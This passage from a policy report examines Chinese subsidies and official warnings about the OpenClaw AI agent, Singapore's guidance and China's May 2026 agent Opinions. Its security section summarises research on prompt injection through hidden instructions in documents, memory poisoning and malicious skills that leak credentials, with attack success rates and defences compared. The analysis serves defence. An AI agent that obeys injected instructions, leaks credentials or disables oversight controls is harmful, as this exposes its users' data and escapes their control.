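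Other governments also shifted their focus from OpenClaw to one-person companies. Guangdong, Longgang's province, issued 18 measures for such companies on 16 March (*18 measures to boost OPC!*, 2026). Seven national ministries and agencies, including the MIIT, called on 18 June for faster development of AI one-person companies. On 29 June Hangzhou, which includes Xiaoshan, issued a plan to attract 5,000 high-growth start-ups by 2028 (full list of targets in Hangzhou government, *Hangzhou launches three-year AI entrepreneurship plan*, 2026). Jiangsu, the province of Wuxi, Changshu and Nanjing, issued its own measures in July (Jiangsu government, *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development*, 2026).

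Haizhu in Guangzhou is a useful comparison because it formally adopted its measures, on 24 June. Yangcheng Evening News's *单项扶持最高500万元！广州海珠出台人工智能OPC创新发展措施* (2026) ("Haizhu issues measures for AI OPCs") reports that each company can receive up to 300,000 yuan a year towards its operations. The district also helps pay for computing and rewards companies for winning orders, but does not require any particular agent. The Qianhai authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* ("Supporting measures for Qianhai's OPC communities") still names OpenClaw, and offers teams up to three months' free use of a platform that includes OpenClaw installation.

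### Paying for a fad

Critics could object that the districts were spending public money on a passing craze. In March, China Daily reported on a proposal that called for rationality and warned against "hyping myths" about OpenClaw. The drafts appeared just before worldwide downloads of the program peaked in mid-March, and by April people in China were paying to have it removed. A lobster service zone that opened in May would have been offering free installation of a program that many visitors no longer wanted.

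The speed of the drafts strengthens this objection. Six places published similar packages within a week, which left little time to find out whether local companies needed them. Beijing's Dongcheng district later gave the public only seven days to comment on its subsidies for one-person companies because demand was so urgent, according to Beijing News's *北京多区竞发“英雄帖” AI“一人公司”迎来黄金时代* (2026) ("Beijing districts compete for AI one-person companies"). When every district offers free computing and cheap offices, the subsidies may mostly affect where founders register their companies rather than whether they start them.

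Longgang's government partly answered this kind of criticism, although it was defending its general AI subsidies and not the Lobster Ten. Companies had asked it to raise the limits, and one wanted several million yuan or more for robots instead of 1 million. The government refused, saying that higher limits would strain its budget and be unfair to other projects. It said the subsidies were meant to encourage companies to try a technology for the first time, not to cover most of the cost, and that very large grants would do little more for the industry.

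This is a reasonable defence of the OpenClaw voucher too. A company that received 40% of its costs would still pay the other 60%, so it would have good reason not to buy an agent it did not expect to use. If the trial failed, the district would lose a limited sum, and the company could apply what it learned to the next agent. The defence is much weaker for free installation and free computing, where the user risks almost nothing. It also depends on companies continuing to use agents after the subsidy ends, and no district has published figures on that.

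The move to one-person companies is a better answer to the charge of chasing a fad, since a founder can replace OpenClaw with another agent and keep the business. But Securities Daily lists several weaknesses in these companies, including unclear liability, little ability to withstand shocks and many businesses offering much the same thing. If one person with a cheap agent can start a translation or design service in a week, so can thousands of others, and prices will fall. Customers would benefit, but the district might be left with many founders who cannot pay rent once the free period ends.

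Beijing's districts have tried to address this by finding customers for their founders. Dongcheng collects work from local tourist sites, old brands and shopping streets into an "order pool" and shares it out among one-person companies. Haizhu's reward for winning orders has a similar purpose, and it is harder to earn for companies whose products have no demand.

The case for Haizhu's computing subsidy is weaker. The subsidy covers up to half of a company's costs, to a maximum of 200,000 yuan a year, and rises with the number of tokens the company uses. An agent that takes fifty attempts to finish a task uses far more tokens than one that succeeds on the first. The company still has to pay at least half the bill, which discourages deliberate waste, but it could receive a smaller subsidy if it improves its software and uses fewer tokens.

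## How large the measured risks are and whether precautions reduce them

The districts that offered to pay for OpenClaw and the bodies that kept it off office computers in effect judged differently how much harm it would do. Most of the measurements come from outside the Chinese authorities. Security companies have scanned the internet for unprotected copies, researchers have attacked test installations, and Singapore's government has judged where the program is fit for use. The large totals that Chinese colleges passed on to their staff are weak evidence of the risk in offices. The controlled tests are more useful, and they suggest that limiting what the agent can reach protects an office more than filtering what it reads.

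### Exposed machines

A report by the Chinese security company Sangfor, reposted by Xiamen University's Tan Kah Kee College, puts the number of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet at more than 135,000. Shanghai Jian Qiao University gives a total of more than 340,000.

The lower figure comes from SecurityScorecard, which scans the public internet for OpenClaw's control page. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the first 24 hours of scanning found more than 40,000 instances, and that the number kept rising on a dashboard updated every 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the early count as 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. The 135,000 figure was a later reading. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, in the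 technology site The Register, dates it only "as of this writing", while Sangfor dates it to 9 February.

Sangfor then lists the 40,214 instances as a new scan in early March, although SiliconANGLE (2026) had already reported the same 28,663 addresses on 9 February. The later date makes exposure appear to have fallen by two-thirds in a month. Sangfor also compares the 12,812 instances that an attacker could take over remotely with the 135,000, but they belong to the earlier batch of 40,214. About a third of that batch was therefore vulnerable, not the tenth that Sangfor's comparison implies.

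Jian Qiao University attributes its figure of 340,000 only to "public security monitoring data". The most likely source, though this is an inference, is a public "watchboard" of reachable OpenClaw instances. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* gives the watchboard's total as more than 250,000, and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives it as 605,904, so the total probably passed 340,000 between those two reports. If the watchboard keeps machines listed after they go offline, its total can only grow, which would explain why it is so much higher than the other counts.

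The company Censys, which published its search terms, counted 21,639 instances on 31 January in *OpenClaw in the Wild* by looking for the titles of the program's control pages. On 31 March the security blog CyberDesserts ran a different query on Censys's data and found 63,070 instances that had answered a scan within the past day or so. Its post, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), concludes that exposure had fallen by 53% since SecurityScorecard's count in February. This is doubtful because Censys and SecurityScorecard count differently. SecurityScorecard's own figures for mid-March add up to 133,900 active instances in China and the United States alone.

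| Date | Worldwide | China | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Second to the United States | Censys |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | Largest share | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| 9 February | More than 135,000 | No separate figure | SecurityScorecard, in Tan Kah Kee College's notice |
| 31 March | 63,070 | About half on Chinese companies' clouds | CyberDesserts, with Censys data |
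| Undated | 605,904 | 345,097 | Watchboard, in fanweixiao |

China's share is just as uncertain. It is 57% on the watchboard, but MEXC's *OpenClaw faces scrutiny as RCE risk, MIIT curbs surface* (2026) relays a claim, attributed to China's National Cybersecurity Notification Center, that about 23,000 of more than 200,000 instances are in China, or roughly 11%. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, could not corroborate either count. The half that CyberDesserts found on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu may not all be in China, since these companies also rent out servers abroad.

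An instance counts as "exposed" if a stranger can load its control page over the internet. Censys found that most of the pages it reached still required an access token, so a visitor could see the login page but not give the agent commands. A scan also doesn't show whose data a machine holds, so an empty rented server counts the same as a server holding a company's customer database.

The main limitation of the scans is that they provide little information about office computers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, found that 98.6% of its 17,470 instances were on cloud or hosting services. The scans would miss a bank clerk's laptop, which could still be attacked through prompt injection because the agent fetches the hostile text itself. The scans therefore support the advice to keep the control page off the internet, but they are little help in deciding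 whether a state office should use OpenClaw.

### Counting flaws

Sangfor's report lists at least 110 disclosed flaws by 28 February, and more than 80 with a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws) by early March. Both totals circulated in Chinese notices. They are compatible if some of the 110 had no CVE number yet, though Sangfor doesn't explain the difference. Attack code was public for three of the flaws.

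Later totals are higher and differ more from one another. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by the Singaporean regulator IMDA, cites more than 400 CVEs by late April, including over 100 high-severity and over 10 critical ones. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite a total of just over 130 in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, from a different tracker that they consulted in early May.

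A high count is a reason to distrust old copies of the program, but many of the entries describe flaws that the developers had fixed before publication. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32049* (2026), for example, describes a flaw that could make the program unstable. It was published on 21 March, about a month after the version that fixed the flaw, and the American cybersecurity agency's assessment lists no known exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) was published on 23 April, and its flaw was fixed in a version numbered for 31 March. The count also rises when more researchers examine a program, and few hobby projects have attracted as many as OpenClaw.

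In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and the 180 of 358 security-tagged issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page that described a concrete problem. The developers had closed 137 of the 180 issues and left 43 open. The researchers did not verify that an attacker could exploit each problem. They found that the same failure kept recurring, in which something untrusted influenced the model and the model then used a tool with access to something valuable. They therefore concluded that the reports were not isolated bugs.

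### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Tan Kah Kee College's notice says that more than 820 skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the total, were malicious. A table in the same notice gives the right proportion, about 8% of 10,700 skills. Later checks found that a much smaller share were malicious.

| Date in 2026 | Skills checked | Malicious | Share | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% | Koi Security, in Tan Kah Kee College's notice |
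| Mid-February | About 10,700 | 824 | 8% | Koi Security, in IMDA |
| 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% | *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) |
| 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) |

The share fell mostly because the marketplace grew, and partly because of removals. The methods also differ. For *From Instructions to Exploits*, a program flagged 2,473 suspicious skills, and researchers confirmed 627 of them, about a quarter, by hand. Two publishers had uploaded 88% of the confirmed cases. ClawHub later removed everything by those two, and by 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar concentration in February, when analysts traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

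In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, used verdicts from the marketplace's automated checks and warned against treating them as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. The checks marked 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, as "suspicious", but many of these may be legitimate skills that request a lot of access, such as one that manages a whole mailbox.

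An office that relied on one scanner would risk missing malicious skills. The three scanners that Koc and colleagues compared all flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and a single scanner accounted for 82% of the flagged skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that already ran security checks, including ClawHub.

The share of skills on the site that are malicious also doesn't show how often people install them. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the February attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones. Sangfor points out that a skill removed from ClawHub keeps running on every machine that already has it. A workplace that approves twenty skills and blocks the rest avoids most of this problem, whichever count of malicious skills is right.

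### What happens when researchers attack the agent

Niu and colleagues ran 406 attacks in copies of real agent software. They planted fake passwords and keys in each test machine, then checked whether these appeared anywhere they should not, such as in a message or log file. Of the attacks, 100 used malicious skills or plugins, 60 tampered with the agent's memory or settings, 146 tested whether credentials leaked while the agent worked, and 100 hid instructions in documents that the user asked it to read.

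They compared the March version of OpenClaw with two offshoots. NVIDIA's NemoClaw separates the gateway from the part that runs tools, while SeClaw adds a sandbox, checks on skills and other defences. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
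| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

On ordinary OpenClaw, switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.6 improved safety as much as adding all of SeClaw's defences to GPT-5.4. This might be awkward for a Chinese office, because the safest model tested is American. Niu and colleagues tested no Chinese model, so their results do not show how OpenClaw would behave with DeepSeek or Qwen.

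Every task in these tests was an attack or a trap, and the tests of malicious skills began with the skill already on the machine, so the percentages don't measure the chance that a day's work ends in a leak. Some "successes" were also fairly mild, since a password written to a log on the same computer counts even if no outsider reads it.

Other researchers have obtained very different rates for OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 19.4% of attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a test of 47 scenarios in which OpenClaw's default defences stopped only 17%. Differences in the attacks and models tested can easily produce a gap this large, so no single percentage describes how safe OpenClaw is, and comparisons within one study are more reliable.

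*A Systematic Security Evaluation* compares OpenClaw with products that Chinese users adopted in the belief that they were safer. MiniMax's MaxClaw did slightly better than OpenClaw, with 16.0% of attacks succeeding. The rate was 29.6% for ArkClaw, 40.8% for Moonshot's KimiClaw, 49.5% for AutoClaw and 54.9% for Tencent's QClaw. The results are from April, and the companies may have improved their products since. A successful attack on a cloud version may also do less damage if the user has given it few files. Still, an office that barred OpenClaw and allowed QClaw could have ended up with the more vulnerable program.

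An agent's memory makes attacks last longer. In tests on a live OpenClaw installation described in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), researchers first tried to plant false content in the agent's lasting files, then checked whether it caused a harmful action. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks*, the success rate rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74% once the researchers had corrupted either the agent's skills, its identity files or its stored knowledge. Restarting the agent after an incident is therefore not enough to protect an office, because the planted text is still on the disk.

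### Which precautions work

The Chinese guidelines rely mainly on isolation, narrow permissions, careful choice of skills and human approval. The tests support some of these precautions better than others.

The most effective precaution is to remove the ability that an attack relies on. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw but never on SeClaw, which does not load plugins bundled with skills. On the first two, the choice of model made no difference, because a plugin runs as ordinary code and never passes through the model. Niu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, which is that SeClaw's users lose those plugins. A workplace can make the same trade-off by forbidding plugins bundled with skills.

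SeClaw's restrictions on what a skill may do lowered the success rate of the relevant attacks by 28 percentage points. Its filter for hostile text lowered it by only 6 points, and its protection for the agent's memory by 1. Some changes made attacks more successful. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, hidden instructions in documents succeeded 58% of the time on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw's more structured forms led the model to fill in passwords it had previously left out.

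Isolating an agent can leave sensitive data exposed. NemoClaw separates the gateway from the tools, but this improved the average by less than two points because the agent could still reach the planted passwords. Running the agent on a separate computer has the same limit, since it does little to protect the files the agent needs for its job.

A more promising design uses two agents, one that reads outside text and another that acts. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test of 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent. Only 2 succeeded against the two-agent design, and none did when the first agent also had to pass on its findings in a fixed format. With the fixed format alone, 92 succeeded. Because the attacks were chosen for beating the old design, an attacker who knew about the new one might do better. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*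 (2026) cites work in which attackers bypassed twelve other defences more than 90% of the time, though it also describes changes to the architecture as the most promising approach.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in a journal article also called *OpenClaw in the Wild*, explain why one filter is unlikely to be enough. They follow attacks across five boundaries: incoming message channels, the agent's sessions and memory, its tools, outside content, and third-party extensions. They describe prompt injection, memory poisoning and malicious skills as stages of the same problem, in which untrusted material gains authority as it moves through the system. They recommend defences at each boundary, including integrity checks on memory. SeClaw's one-point result suggests that such checks need to improve before an office can rely on them.

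Much of the official advice depends on human approval, which none of this research measures. Niu and colleagues simulated the users in their tests, so the results cannot show how often a tired clerk would approve a bad request.

### Losses and demonstrations

Sangfor's report lists three "confirmed" incidents, but only one is a known theft. In the other two, researchers showed that strangers could have taken real people's data, but not that criminals did. Jamieson O'Reilly found open control pages in January, which is apparently the case that MITRE described. In February, researchers at the security company Wiz found an open database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database exposed about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

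On 25 February, the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied a user's OpenClaw folder, including the keys to every connected service. The malware was a common type that collects many kinds of files, and it did not need a flaw in OpenClaw. OpenClaw made the theft worse by storing so many keys together in plain text.

Other reports are harder to assess. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat article, describes a criminal who offered to sell access to a chief executive's computer and advertised the OpenClaw files on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, but this link does not establish that OpenClaw caused the breaches. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), says researchers confirmed active exploitation and data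 breaches in several countries, but it does not name a victim.

Criminals made the malicious skills, and the February campaign spread programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Nobody has published a count of its victims. From 10 March, Guy Bruneau of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, also recorded attackers searching web servers for OpenClaw's files. The searches apparently all came from one source.

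There is no known confirmed leak through OpenClaw from a Chinese government agency, state enterprise or state bank. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because a state body would have little reason to publicise a leak, and a leak through an agent can look like normal activity. Still, the notices were a precaution against a plausible danger rather than a response to any known disaster in the state sector.

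### What an update can fix

OpenClaw's developers have fixed much of what made early versions easy to attack. Besides the safer default address, new versions require authentication and limit password guessing, according to Sangfor. The best-known flaw of the winter let a malicious website take over even an agent with no direct connection to the internet. The developers fixed it on 29 January, before it became public, and fixed a later flaw of the same kind within 24 hours. An office that installs updates promptly is therefore much safer than the scans of early February suggest.

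Other weaknesses come from the design but are avoidable. Sangfor said that storing keys in plain text was an architectural problem that the developers had not fundamentally solved. Niu and colleagues add that skills and plugins inherit all of the agent's privileges, whereas a phone app needs separate permission to use the camera or the contacts. The developers could add similar limits to OpenClaw, though this would make it somewhat less convenient to use.

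The weakness behind prompt injection is harder to fix with an update, and it affects any agent that reads text from strangers, including the banks' own agents and Futian's. Models differ greatly in how well they resist it. Hidden instructions in documents worked 17% of the time on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and 67% with Gemini 3 Flash. A later model may lower the rate further, but a bank that processes thousands of documents a day would need an extremely low one.

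All these tests used versions older than OpenClaw 2.0, which has a masked field for keys and a check for excessive permissions. These features address two of the known problems, but no comparable test of their effect is known.

### Singapore's verdict

Singapore is a useful comparison because its government also worried about OpenClaw but published its reasoning. IMDA's case study of 14 May drew on the experience of the government's technology agency (GovTech), the Cyber Security Agency, and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Some of these companies sell agents or cloud services, so they had an interest in a favourable conclusion. IMDA decided that the aim was to use autonomous agents with clear limits rather than avoid them.

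IMDA advises organisations not to use the open-source version in mission-critical environments, which it defines to include any system that handles sensitive data. It also advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work device that contains such data. It recommends using a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine instead, and cautions against assuming that a container or virtual machine is sufficient on its own.

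Several of IMDA's recommendations go further than the Chinese advice of March:

- The off switch, the logs and the limits on outgoing traffic should be outside the agent's control, so that a hijacked agent cannot disable them.
- An intermediary should insert passwords into the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them.
- The system should enforce human approval, since an agent can forget or bypass a written instruction to ask.
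- Before using the agent, staff should deliberately ask it to do forbidden things and check that it fails.
- After a compromise, they should rebuild the machine from a clean copy instead of restarting it.

The Cyber Security Agency's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), issued two weeks later, turned this into separate lists for individuals and organisations. The agency also told organisations to verify for themselves whether offshoots such as NemoClaw met their security needs. That was good advice, because NemoClaw improved little on OpenClaw in Niu and colleagues' tests.

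Singapore thus judged confined use workable, but its advice would still have kept the original OpenClaw off most of the computers that China's notices covered. For example, a clerk at a Singaporean bank who followed the advice could not install the program on an office laptop with customer records. However, Singapore also explained how an organisation could run an agent on a separate machine with harmless data, while the strictest Chinese notices reportedly only told staff not to install OpenClaw.

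### The data that would decide

The controlled tests measure how often an attack works once the agent encounters it. To choose between excluding OpenClaw and regulating it, an office would also need to know how often its agents encounter attacks, and nobody has published that for ordinary office work.

The risk depends heavily on how many incoming emails are hostile. Suppose 1,000 employees each let an agent read 50 outside emails a day, and one email in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction. The agents would encounter one every two days. An attack would succeed about every 12 days with the best model, which has a 17% attack success rate, and every 3 days with the worst, at 67%. If only one email in 10 million were hostile, an attack would succeed roughly every three years with the best model and every ten months with the worst. The higher rate of hostile emails would be intolerable for a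 bank, but the lower one might be acceptable if the agent could reach nothing valuable.

Futian's district government could collect some of this evidence safely. It could put harmless hidden instructions into test permit applications, count how many its agent follows, and record how many of the resulting mistakes its staff notice. Repeating the test with Chinese models and with OpenClaw 2.0 would fill the largest gaps in the published studies.

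To know whether the restrictions reduced the risk, the state bodies that restricted OpenClaw would also have to find out what their employees did instead. Sangfor reports that staff at 22% of monitored companies had installed it privately. A ban that makes most of those people stop prevents leaks, with some loss of convenience. But if they move the same files to an agent on their own phones, the office loses its logs and its control over permissions, and a supervised agent would probably be safer than a ban.

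## Whether the warnings and the subsidies contradict each other

On paper, the warnings and the subsidies did not conflict, because they applied to different people. The notices told staff of state bodies what to keep off their office computers, while the districts offered money to companies and founders. A private company in Longgang could claim a voucher for OpenClaw without violating the notices, even if staff at a nearby state bank had to avoid the program.

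The two policies overlapped in places. The Longgang government's demonstration award for OpenClaw projects covered government services, as well as manufacturing, business parks and medicine. A project that put the agent in a government office could have won this award while another part of the state was telling its own staff not to install it. Officials could still have followed both policies by using a system their office had approved, as Futian's staff did.

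Free installation is harder to reconcile with the warnings. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" with the start-up Moonshot on 14 March, where Moonshot's engineers installed the program for attendees. Three days earlier, the NVDB had published precautions that take some technical skill. The district broke no rule, but it was creating users who would struggle to follow those precautions.

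### Three explanations

Cheng sums up one explanation as "Local sprint, central boundary". Districts compete to attract companies and users, and the central authorities set the limits. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, says in Domino Theory's *OpenClaw and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* that this arrangement dates from the reforms of the 1980s. The central government chooses the general direction and lets local governments try out policies, so that it can see which ones to adopt nationally. Local governments also try to outdo each other, and Xu says that Jiangsu, Wuxi's province, feels under pressure from Hangzhou's success with humanoid robots.

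People who favour this explanation disagree about how deliberate the arrangement was. The Council on Foreign Relations credits China with "a coordinated regulatory apparatus". The consultancy China Policy is more cautious, writing in *China’s OpenClaw boom* that the authorities appeared to be "tacitly allowing local experimentation" and had not issued a unified policy. But the authorities could also appear to be allowing it if central officials had not yet made up their minds.

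Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, offered a different explanation. She said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily quickly, but that the adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was still "outpacing them" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenClaw Frenzy Turns China Into Agentic AI’s Biggest Test Bed*). If she is right, the districts acted before regulators had time to set rules.

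Schaefer is also the main proponent of the third explanation, poor coordination between levels of government. *Raising lobsters* (Wain-Williams, 2026) reports her view that central policymakers encourage local governments to support AI "according to local conditions", but the results can be chaotic. She says some local officials cannot tell a viable AI project from hype, and many provinces may try to develop robotics at once without any of them building an effective industry. With OpenClaw, there was "momentum for anything AI-related" until the central government had to tell everyone to hold on.

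An official in an eastern province gave Nikkei Asia an account that supports this view. She said many of the local moves were "simply following the trend", and that governments had to talk about AI all the time or risk appearing to lag behind. Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was about to issue its own OpenClaw policies, although she thought even her province had little foundation for an AI industry. She is one anonymous source, but she could observe motives that outside analysts have to infer.

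All three explanations fit the basic facts of March. They differ more in what they lead one to expect afterwards.

| Explanation | Proponents | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Cheng, Lu Xu | Central rules set limits but leave local promotion in place, and the centre adopts local experiments that work |
| Regulators outpaced | Schaefer | Detailed rules arrive after most people have decided whether to use OpenClaw |
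| Poor coordination | Schaefer, with support from Nikkei Asia's official | Local terms vary for no clear reason, the centre corrects the districts, and districts move on to the next fashion |

### The evidence from March

The warnings began before the subsidies. The MIIT issued its first warning on 5 February, a month before Longgang published its draft. *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* (Baptista, 9 March) reported that the districts went ahead while regulators were warning about the program's access to personal data. According to AI Safety in China, 13 Chinese companies also signed safety commitments for agents in general in early February, and China was already drafting standards for agent security.

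Regulators had therefore noticed the problem before the craze. Schaefer's first explanation better fits the detailed advice, which CNCERT and the NVDB published on 10 and 11 March, when OpenClaw was already popular. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes that week's warnings as an attempt to cool the frenzy.

Differences in the local drafts' security terms suggest that nobody was coordinating them. Wuxi's draft had security terms, while Longgang's, published two days earlier, had none for the companies it subsidised. If the central government had planned for districts to promote OpenClaw within limits, it could easily have given them security terms to copy. No central authority is known to have asked any district to amend or withdraw its draft. That counts against the prediction that the central government would correct the districts,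 though officials in Beijing may simply have thought the sums too small to act on.

A national platform also encouraged people to use OpenClaw, so warnings and promotion did not divide neatly between the centre and the districts. China Policy reports that the National Supercomputing Internet Platform, a state-backed computing service, offered each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens over two weeks, then charged a discounted 0.1 yuan per million. At that price, the free tokens were worth only 1 yuan. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, argued in discussing OpenClaw that a good agent should be both capable and honest about risks. Shanghai ran competitions and supported start-ups, which qualifies Cheng's claim that the cities of Beijing and Shanghai were mainly setting boundaries.

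### What the May 2026 Opinions contain

On 8 May the CAC, the MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued the May 2026 Opinions, China's first national policy devoted to AI agents. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 19 of the 38 numbered items describe uses of agents that the authorities want to encourage.

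The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and act. OpenClaw fits every part of this definition, since it reads messages, keeps memory files, plans its steps, replies to its user and runs commands. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the software, which model it calls or whether anybody sells it, so Agricultural Bank of China's in-house agent and a hobbyist's copy of OpenClaw both count.

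In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed phone assistants, agents built into devices and cloud agents as the main products. The official said their high autonomy and broad permissions created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The authorities did not mention OpenClaw by name, but these risks are close to the dangers CNCERT had described in March.

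Item 6, on who decides, calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision. The authorities gave no examples, so the ones below are only illustrations for an agent that handles email.

| Class of decision | Who makes it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved to the user | The user, even if the agent is technically able to | Accepting a contract |
| Needing authorisation | The agent, after the user has given permission | Sending a reply to a customer |
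| Autonomous | The agent, though the user is entitled to know and has the final say | Moving a newsletter to a folder |

This would be a considerable change for a program that, by default, can do whatever its user's account can do. Most of the difficult cases concern the boundary between the second and third classes. Geopolitechs raises the question of whether an agent may make payments, delete files or submit government forms automatically, which the Opinions leave open. Prompt injection is another difficulty, because an agent may treat a stranger's hidden instruction as its user's permission. In item 7, the authorities call for developing built-in rules and "behavioral guardrails" but do not specify a design.

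Item 11 is the most relevant to state offices because it sorts agents by where they are used and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses to allow. They can also require companies to file details of an agent with the authorities, have it tested and recall it if it is unsafe. For lower-risk uses, the authorities prefer to rely on companies checking their own compliance, reports to the authorities, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

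A recall makes sense for an agent that a company sells. Regulators could order Tencent to withdraw QClaw, for instance. But nobody sells the original OpenClaw, and no regulator can retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. For those copies, advice to users and employers' rules would still matter more than a recall.

The authorities give daily entertainment and office work as examples of lower-risk use. Two months earlier, state bodies had treated an agent on an office computer as dangerous enough to restrict. The two positions are compatible if "office work" means drafting slides at an ordinary company, and a bank or ministry counts as sensitive because of the data it holds. Geopolitechs expects roughly this, predicting that general office agents will mostly need user authorisation, privacy protection and logs, while agents that approve loans or government applications will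 face filing, testing and audits. But the Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, and a bank clerk who uses an agent to sort email is doing both office work and work in finance.

In item 29, the authorities propose exploring agents that assist with administrative approvals, answer policy questions around the clock and tell people which services they could apply for. Futian's agent was already assisting with health permits. Other items cover courts, public safety, city management and public tenders, and item 21 recommends agents that help banks judge credit risk and detect fraud. The national authorities were thus encouraging agents in the same kinds of institution that had received the notices. The notices are therefore unlikely to have reflected a central decision to keep agents out of government, although they may well have reflected a decision to keep out copies that staff installed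 themselves.

The Opinions fit the division of labour better than anything published in March. In them, the authorities call for pilot programmes in industrial clusters and for demonstration projects, which Longgang and Wuxi had already offered to fund, but also set limits. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls this combination a "familiar dual-track playbook", and Geopolitechs describes it as "deploy first, govern along the way".

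However, the authorities did not say what districts may subsidise or ask them to attach security conditions to the money. This was an obvious place to settle how local promotion should relate to central warnings, if Beijing had wanted to do so. The division of labour seems to describe policy as it stood by May more accurately than what officials had planned in March.

### Whether the Opinions are binding

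The Opinions are a policy document with no start date and no penalties, so a company cannot be fined simply for departing from them. Under many of the items, officials are to "explore", "encourage" or "study" something. Even the filing, testing and recalls in item 11 are to follow existing laws, regulations and security standards, so a regulator would need another rule to compel a company. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "guidelines" and gives no effective date.

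They still matter inside the government. The three issuing bodies promised to write supporting policies and monitor progress, and lower-level officials have good reason to act on a document from their superiors. A district that wanted to keep funding agents could cite it, and so could a regulator that wanted to test them.

The Opinions are easy to confuse with the Interim Measures for AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, a binding regulation that the CAC introduced in April and that took effect on 15 July 2026. The Measures cover services that imitate human personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), they exclude workplace assistants and customer service bots. They would not cover an OpenClaw agent that files invoices, but it is less clear whether they would cover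 one that its owner has set up as a virtual girlfriend.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen also used for characters that users could create and talk to. Both withdrew the feature in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). New rules on AI companions were probably a large part of the reason, although Doubao cited only a "product adjustment". Liu Dingding, an internet commentator quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies might also have wanted to spend less on products with little commercial future. Either way, the companies removed products as a binding rule took effect, and no comparable withdrawal is known to have followed the Opinions.

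### The rules that followed

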